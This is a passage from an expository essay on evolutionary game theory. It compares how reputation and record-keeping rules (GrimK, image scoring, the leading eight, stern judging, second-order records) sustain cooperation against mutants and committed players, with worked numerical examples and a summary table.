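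Invasion analysis tests whether the mutants' share grows while the residents' state stays fixed. For steady-state robustness, the mutants' share is fixed, and the test is whether there is a state close to the residents' original one in which the residents' rule is still the best. Both the share and the state can change in the simulations, which cover only four pairs of rules.

An invader can move residents out of even a stable state. In the model that Mylius and Diekmann analysed, the residents are annuals, which breed after one year and die. On their own, they alternate between good and bad years. Biennial mutants, which live for two years, exploit this cycle better than the annuals do if they are timed well, so their numbers grow at first. But their growth can push the annuals into a different pattern in which biennials do badly. The biennials then disappear, and the annuals do not return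 to their earlier pattern.

In the Grim2 population, the mutants also vanish and leave the residents in a different state. But biennials have to succeed for a while before they can change the residents' state, whereas at an unstable steady state even mutants with negative invasion fitness can do so. The incumbents would count as having repelled the mutants under a test that checks only whether mutants spread, even though cooperation fell from 84% of meetings to 42%.

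### Why refusals make GrimK unstable

All of this instability comes from the marks that players get for refusing bad partners. Without these marks, G would be flat.

*Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies records that depend on the partner's action as well as the player's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, such records can mark a player for defecting against a cooperator but not for defecting against a defector. If everyone follows the rule, a player with a good record gets marks only through noise, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many bad partners she meets.

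The number of players with clean records then depends only on how many there were in the previous period, and settles at a single value. The number with one mark settles next, then the number with two, and so on up to the threshold. Clark and colleagues prove that there is exactly one steady state and that the population converges to it from any starting point. They add that this depends on noise being equally common for every outcome, and that otherwise there may again be several steady states.

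They also note that because these equilibria are strict, following the rule remains optimal while the population returns to the steady state, provided it starts close enough. The same reasoning applies to GrimK at a stable steady state. After a small disturbance, the records stay close to their old values, so the margins stay positive and nobody has a reason to depart from the rule during the recovery. At an unstable steady state, the records eventually move too far for the original margins to guarantee that following the rule is still optimal.

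## Other records and other kinds of mutant

In GrimK, a player's record is a count of defections, and the robustness theorem covers only mutants with a different threshold. Other models give players less information, more information or a different kind. They also include mutants that differ from the incumbents in other ways, and use different tests of stability.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring in 1998. Its simplest form uses a one-sided donation game, in which only the donor can give up c so that the recipient gets b. Donors who help get a good score and donors who refuse get a bad one, whoever the recipient was. The rule is to help recipients with good scores and refuse the others.

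Since the recipient's score doesn't affect the donor's, helping selectively is never strictly best. The donor does best to help everyone if a good score is worth more than c, and nobody if it is worth less.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calculates what a good score is worth. In its model, a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average he is a recipient once between one turn as donor and the next. A good score brings him help then, so it is worth b. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and observers assign the wrong score 5% of the time. Helping raises a donor's chance of a good score from 5% to 95%, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. This is more than c, so he gains by helping even recipients with bad scores.

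Errors also spread bad scores, because a player who refuses someone with a bad score gets a bad score in turn. If h is the share of good scores and e the error rate, a steady state requires h = (1 − e)h + e(1 − h). The only solution is h = 1/2, however rare errors are. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an image scorer earns 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A mutant who ignores scores and helps everyone has a good score 95% of the time, and so earns 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85.

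As these mutants spread, fewer players look at scores and a good score loses value. Once the mutants make up more than about 63% of the population, never helping is the most profitable rule.

Heller and Mohlin report that cooperation under image scoring was unstable in Leimar and Hammerstein's 2001 simulations. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) concluded that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

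A more forgiving version of the rule can remove the advantage of helping everyone, but only by making every donor indifferent between helping and refusing. Under "Generous Scoring", observers give a refuser a good score with probability 1 − c/((1 − 2e)b), which is 63% in the example. Helping then improves a donor's score just enough to offset c, so any rare mutant, even one who never helps, earns the same as the incumbents. Glynatsi and colleagues call such rules equalizers and note that they are equilibria but not evolutionarily stable, because neutral mutants can enter.

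The donation game is part of the reason. GrimK gets its strictness from the gap between g and l, but g equals l in the donation game, so a rule there needs another source of strictness.

### Judging the reason for a refusal

Sugden had already described a suitable rule, called "standing", in 1986. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that under this rule a player loses good standing only by failing to help someone who has it. Refusing to help anyone else is therefore strictly better than helping them, as it was for the Shunners. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing remains evolutionarily stable when players make errors.

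An observer needs more information to apply the rule than to apply image scoring. If Alice refuses Bob, an observer judging her has to know whether Bob was in good standing, which depends on whom Bob had refused and on that person's standing, and so on back through the population. The usual models avoid this regress by giving each player a public reputation, either good or bad. An observer then needs to know only what Alice did and what Bob's reputation was at the time.

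Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules of this kind in the 2000s. A **norm** in their sense consists of an action rule, which says whom to help, and an assessment rule, which says how observers judge a donor. Both can depend on the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. That allows 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight norms, now known as the **leading eight**, that sustain almost full cooperation and resist any rare mutant if errors are rare and b exceeds c. They agree on most points:

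| Donor and recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good donor, good recipient | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad donor, good recipient | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | Refuse | Good or bad | Good |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | Depends on the norm | Good or bad | Good or bad |

The eight norms differ only in the three judgements for which the table allows either answer. The first two rows deter cheating and let a cheat make amends. The third protects a donor who punishes, which GrimK can't do.

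*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) studies a strict norm in the group. Under stern judging, donors get a good reputation by helping good recipients or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. The norm emerged from natural selection and mutation in a model that also had selection between groups. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a norm called Staying, under which a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps his existing reputation whether or not he helps.

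People seem to follow most of these principles, but according to Glynatsi and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether people regard a justified refusal as justified.

### Exact conditions when errors are common

Earlier results on the leading eight assumed that errors are vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues derived conditions for any error rate. In their model, the population is infinitely large, its members play donation games with random partners, and everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. Mutants are infinitely rare and use a different action rule. They can't use a different assessment rule, because no individual can change a public reputation system. If mutants don't randomise, there are 15 possible mutants for each norm.

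The test is strictness. Let V be the long-run value of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. In each of the four situations in the table, let d be the amount by which helping, compared with refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if

- dV > c wherever the norm tells the donor to help, and
- dV < c wherever it tells him to refuse.

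For six of the leading eight, those under which all donors help the good and refuse the bad, V has a simple form. It is b/(1 − s), where s measures how long reputations last. More exactly, s is how much more likely a player is to come out of his next turn as donor with a good reputation if he starts it with a good one. Under stern judging and simple standing (another of the eight, which approves of helping anyone), a donor's old reputation has no effect on the new one, so s is zero and V = b. Both norms are then stable if

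b/c > 1/((1 − 2e)(1 − f)(1 − m)),

where e is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, f the chance that a donor fails to help when he means to, and m the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 10%, b has to be at least 1.54 times c.

The two norms share this condition, which is surprising because many simulations had found stern judging to be the most successful of the eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging does better because players lose more by breaking it. With b = 3, c = 1 and e = 0.05 as the only error, a player who refuses to help a good recipient loses 1.7 under either norm. A player who helps a bad recipient loses 1 under simple standing but 3.7 under stern judging, which also takes away the player's good reputation. The smallest loss from breaking the norm is therefore 1 under simple standing and 1.7 under stern judging.

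Staying tolerates the most error of the eight norms. A player with a bad reputation can't improve it while he meets recipients who also have bad reputations, so reputations last longer and a good one is worth more. If observers assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time and make no other errors, solving the equations gives a minimum b/c of about 1.14 under Staying and 1.25 under the other two norms.

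The analysis also finds sixteen other norms that sustain almost full cooperation when errors are rare and b is more than twice c. Under these norms, a player with a bad reputation refuses to help good recipients and gets a good reputation for doing so.

The results of Glynatsi and colleagues are enough to extend the test to a positive share of mutants, a case they don't consider. As long as observers sometimes err, the share of good reputations has exactly one steady state, and the population returns to it. A small group of mutants with another action rule can therefore move that steady state only slightly. Because there are only four situations, a stable norm also has one margin that covers them all, as GrimK does. Each of the leading eight should therefore pass both halves of the test that Clark and colleagues devised for GrimK, with no risk that the old steady state is unstable.

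### Observers who disagree

These results all depend on reputations being public, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a strong idealization. If people form their own opinions, a donor may refuse to help someone he considers bad but others consider good.

Stern judging copes very badly with such disagreement. Suppose that each player keeps a private list of opinions, sees every action and errs independently with probability e. Dan and Eve watch Alice refuse Bob. If Dan considers Bob bad and Eve considers him good, Dan approves of Alice and Eve condemns her, so a disagreement about Bob becomes a disagreement about Alice. Let a be the chance that two observers agree about a player, and let t = 2e(1 − e) be the chance that exactly one of them errs. In a steady state,

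a = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t,

which gives a = 1/2 for any error rate strictly between 0 and 1. The observers end up agreeing no more often than two coin tosses would.

Alice's conduct then has no effect on her reputation, because half the population approves and half condemns her whatever she does to Bob. Mutants who never help are as popular as everyone else, and they save c each time the norm would have required them to help. A norm that is evolutionarily stable with public reputations is therefore not even an equilibrium with private ones.

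*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses a model between these extremes, in which each group has its own view of a player. The probability that a group considers an unconditional defector good is

ru + (1 − r)(q(1 − 2u) + u),

where r is the share of players whom the group considers good and u is the chance of a wrong assessment. The number q is 1 if the norm approves of refusing bad recipients and 0 if it condemns such refusals. With q = 1 and u = 0.05, a defector looks good 14% of the time to a group that thinks well of 90% of players. If the group thinks well of only half of them, he looks good half the time, as under private stern judging. Defectors are hard to recognise in a population where many refusals look justified.

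Private opinions don't always diverge this far. The calculation assumes that observers never share their opinions with each other. Murase and Hilbe showed in 2024 that a single framework can cover both public and private assessment.

### A small share of players who never adapt

Heller and Mohlin change the mutants instead of the norm. Their committed players follow fixed rules, while the others, called normal, choose the best rule given that the committed players exist. Players live forever, care about their average payoff, and see k randomly drawn past actions of their partner. In the main model, a player's choice can depend only on what he sees about the partner. A **perfect equilibrium** is a pattern of behaviour that is the limit of equilibria as the share of committed players shrinks to zero.

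A committed minority undermines cooperation that relies on the threat of contagion. If even one player in a large population always defects, everyone should conclude that cheating has probably begun to spread, even after a long run of honest partners, so cooperating to avoid starting the contagion is pointless.

Equilibria based on indifference fail for a different reason. Committed players don't all behave alike, so a partner whose sample shows more defections is more likely to defect now. Unless g = l, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating then varies with the sample, so the player can't be indifferent after every sample.

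If g > l, always defecting is the only perfect equilibrium, provided that the committed players don't all act like the normal ones. Defecting gains a player the most when the partner cooperates. A player who wants to defect a certain fraction of the time therefore does best to defect against the partners who look most cooperative and cooperate with those who look least cooperative. If all normal players do this, someone who always defects gets at least as much cooperation as anyone else and also gains from every defection. His payoff is then higher than everyone else's, so cooperation breaks down.

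If g < l and players see at least two actions, essentially one pattern of behaviour supports full cooperation. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate.

The split is necessary. If nobody punished a single defection, a player could defect occasionally and usually go unpunished, because partners would rarely see two of his defections in one sample. If everybody punished it, each defection would provoke about k others, and defection would spread through the population.

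Heller and Mohlin give an example with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which committed players defect with probability 1/2 each time. A third of the players seen to defect once are committed, so such a partner defects with probability 1/6. Defecting against him gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3 on average. On average, two later partners see each defection, and each one who punishes it lowers the defector's payoff by l + 1 = 4. If a share q of players punish a single defection, the expected loss is 8q, which equals the gain when q = 1/6.

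GrimK fails with these payoffs because g isn't below l/(1 + l). This doesn't conflict with Heller and Mohlin's result, because in their model players live forever and almost all defections come from committed players and the reactions to them.

### Stable without being strict

The surviving pattern is not a strict equilibrium, because a player who sees one defection does equally well by defecting or cooperating. Lenient players, who punish only two or more defections, earn the same as harsh players, who punish even one.

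It is still evolutionarily stable, for much the same reason as fighting half the time in the Hawk-Dove game. The lenient players earn more when the share of harsh players rises above 1/6, because defecting then reduces a player's payoff too much, and the harsh players earn more when it falls below 1/6. Small groups who change from one rule to the other therefore lose ground, and any other rule earns less from the start.

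Heller and Mohlin also check that a slight disturbance in what players observe doesn't cause widespread defection. In the example, each defection provokes an average of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 further defections, so the chain dies out.

The right share of harsh players depends on how the committed players behave. If the committed players change their behaviour, the population needs some process, such as imitation of successful players, to adjust the share.

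If players are patient enough, the result for g < l also holds in a more conventional model, in which they discount the future and can use any strategy. But Heller and Mohlin suspect that cooperation no longer survives every kind of committed player in this model. The result for g > l is also weaker there, since it rules out full cooperation but perhaps not partial cooperation.

Experiments offer the theory some support. Heller and Mohlin report that when g = l and people see three to six of a partner's past actions, they typically cooperate 50–75% of the time. Heller and Mohlin know of only one experiment in which g and l differ, by Gong and Yang, where g was 0.8 and l was 0.4. People in it cooperated only 30–50% of the time, although they saw ten past actions and some context for each. The lower rate fits the theory only partly, because the theory predicts no cooperation at all.

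### More information can make cooperation harder

Players might see more than the partner's own actions. Heller and Mohlin compare four possibilities, each with a sample of at least two past meetings. A player may see the partner's action, the actions of both players, or only whether there was a "conflict", meaning that at least one of them defected. In the last case, he sees the partner's action only if the other player cooperated. Whether full cooperation is possible depends on how g compares with l and with (l + 1)/2:

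| Payoffs | Partner's actions | Conflicts, or both players' actions | Partner's actions against cooperators only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 1, l = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, players can sustain full cooperation if they see only the partner's side of each meeting, but not if they see both sides. Conflicts show the problem most clearly. To deter cheating, each defection has to provoke at least g/(l + 1) further defections on average, because each of these lowers the cheat's payoff by l + 1. But a conflict appears in both players' histories, so later partners punish the victim as well as the cheat. If g/(l + 1) is above one half, each defection leads to more than one other, and defection spreads.

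Leaving a player's actions toward defectors off the record solves the problem for all payoffs. Players can then refuse to cooperate with a defector without it showing on their record, much as the leading eight let them refuse a bad recipient without losing their reputation. But this result and the one for records of both players' actions hold only for some kinds of committed players. If the committed players defect most of the time, seeing that a partner cheated a cooperator no longer gives anyone a stronger reason to defect on him.

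### Equilibria built on indifference

Heller shows that indifference is just as fragile between two fixed partners who observe each other's actions privately and with errors. A common way to support cooperation in that setting is a **belief-free equilibrium**, in which each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the partner has observed, so neither has to guess what the other knows. Takahashi's equilibria for strangers use the same idea.

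In each round of such an equilibrium, the set of best actions is the same whatever happened before. In a prisoner's dilemma, a mutant who defects whenever defection is among the best actions earns exactly what incumbents earn against incumbents. But he ignores the past, so an incumbent who cooperates with him in one of those rounds loses l and gets nothing for it later. Mutants therefore earn more against mutants than incumbents do, and they spread from any share, however small. If they still cooperate in some rounds, players who always defect can displace them.

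Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if it is trivial, meaning that the players choose an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round, regardless of the past. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means permanent defection. In almost all games, a nontrivial belief-free equilibrium is not even neutrally stable if the players' observations reveal something about each other's actions. Mutants can use what they did and saw in an early round to coordinate their choices in a later one, and so earn more from each other than the incumbents earn from them.

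Sugaya and Takahashi found that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Heller concludes from the two results together that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to both kinds of change. This conclusion doesn't apply to GrimK, where both players read the same record. Even with private observations, stable cooperation is possible if the players' errors are closely enough correlated.

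### What richer records can support

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues ask how much cooperation each kind of record can support in a strict equilibrium. They distinguish three kinds:

- A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions. GrimK's count is an example.
- A second-order record also takes account of what his partners did to him.
- An interdependent record can also depend on the partner's record, as the leading eight require.

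They first prove that a steady state exists for any strategy under first-order and second-order records. For interdependent records, the proof also requires that, for each record a player might have, his partners' records fall into a finite number of classes that affect it differently. Without this condition, there may be no steady state. For example, suppose that after each meeting both players' records become one more than the higher of the two. If players survive each period with probability above one half, the records rise without ever settling.

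With second-order records, almost everyone can cooperate in the limit of long lives and little noise, whatever g and l are. A player stays in good standing as long as all his meetings end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. A justified refusal therefore doesn't harm a player's standing, and nobody has to look up the partner's history to judge it.

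This rule would be vulnerable to mutants. If a mutant in good standing defects on an incumbent who cooperates, both lose good standing, because the outcome is neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. When everyone follows the rule, only noise can cause this.

First-order records allow cooperation in fewer cases. The condition given earlier for almost full cooperation was that g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². The same condition is necessary for any cooperation at all if there is noise and two players never settle for an outcome when both would do better with another that is also in both their interests to carry out. With g = 1.2, for example, l has to be above 2.64.

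When g is at least 1, some players, like those with exactly four marks in an earlier example, must cooperate even with partners who are going to defect. Clark and colleagues call them supercooperators, and their share of the population must stay below 1/(1 + g). Someone who defects all his life earns 1 + g from each supercooperator he meets, so if their share reached that limit, a newborn would do at least as well by always defecting. With g = 1.2, the limit is about 45%.

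First-order records are enough for any values of g and l if players can walk away from a meeting, provided that when both walk away, each gets less than from mutual cooperation but more than a player who tries to cooperate or defect with someone who leaves. Players aren't tempted to walk away from a cooperator, so walking away doesn't need to count against them, and they can shun a cheat without damaging their own records.

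In these results, robustness means strictness. Clark and colleagues don't add a positive share of mutants, and a strict rule doesn't necessarily survive such a share, as with the rule based on even and odd numbers of marks. It would take a separate proof to show that these richer equilibria pass the test GrimK passes.

| What players observe | Mutants admitted | What must hold after entry | Result |
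| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of recorded defections (GrimK) | A small fixed share with another threshold | A nearby steady state exists, and GrimK is strictly optimal in it | Robust equilibria exist up to the maximum good-record share if g < l/(1 + l), with long lives and little noise |
| The recipient's score (image scoring) | Rare players who ignore scores | Incumbents earn more | Fails in the donation game |
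| Public reputations (leading eight), in Glynatsi and colleagues | Infinitely rare players with another action rule | The prescribed action is strictly best in all four situations | Stable if b/c is high enough for the error rates |
| Private opinions formed independently (stern judging) | Rare players who never help | Incumbents earn more | Fails |
| Two or more past actions of the partner, in Heller and Mohlin | A small share committed to fixed rules | Normal players' rules are best replies as that share shrinks to zero | Full cooperation if g < l, only defection if g > l |
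| Private, noisy signals about a fixed partner (belief-free equilibria), in Heller | A small group with any other strategy | Mutants earn less (evolutionary stability) | Only trivial equilibria pass |
| Second-order records, in Clark and colleagues | No positive share | Not tested; the equilibrium is strict before entry | Almost full cooperation for any g and l, with long lives and little noise |
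| First-order records that list actions in order, in Clark and colleagues | No positive share | Not tested; the equilibrium is strict before entry | Almost full cooperation if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g², with long lives and little noise |
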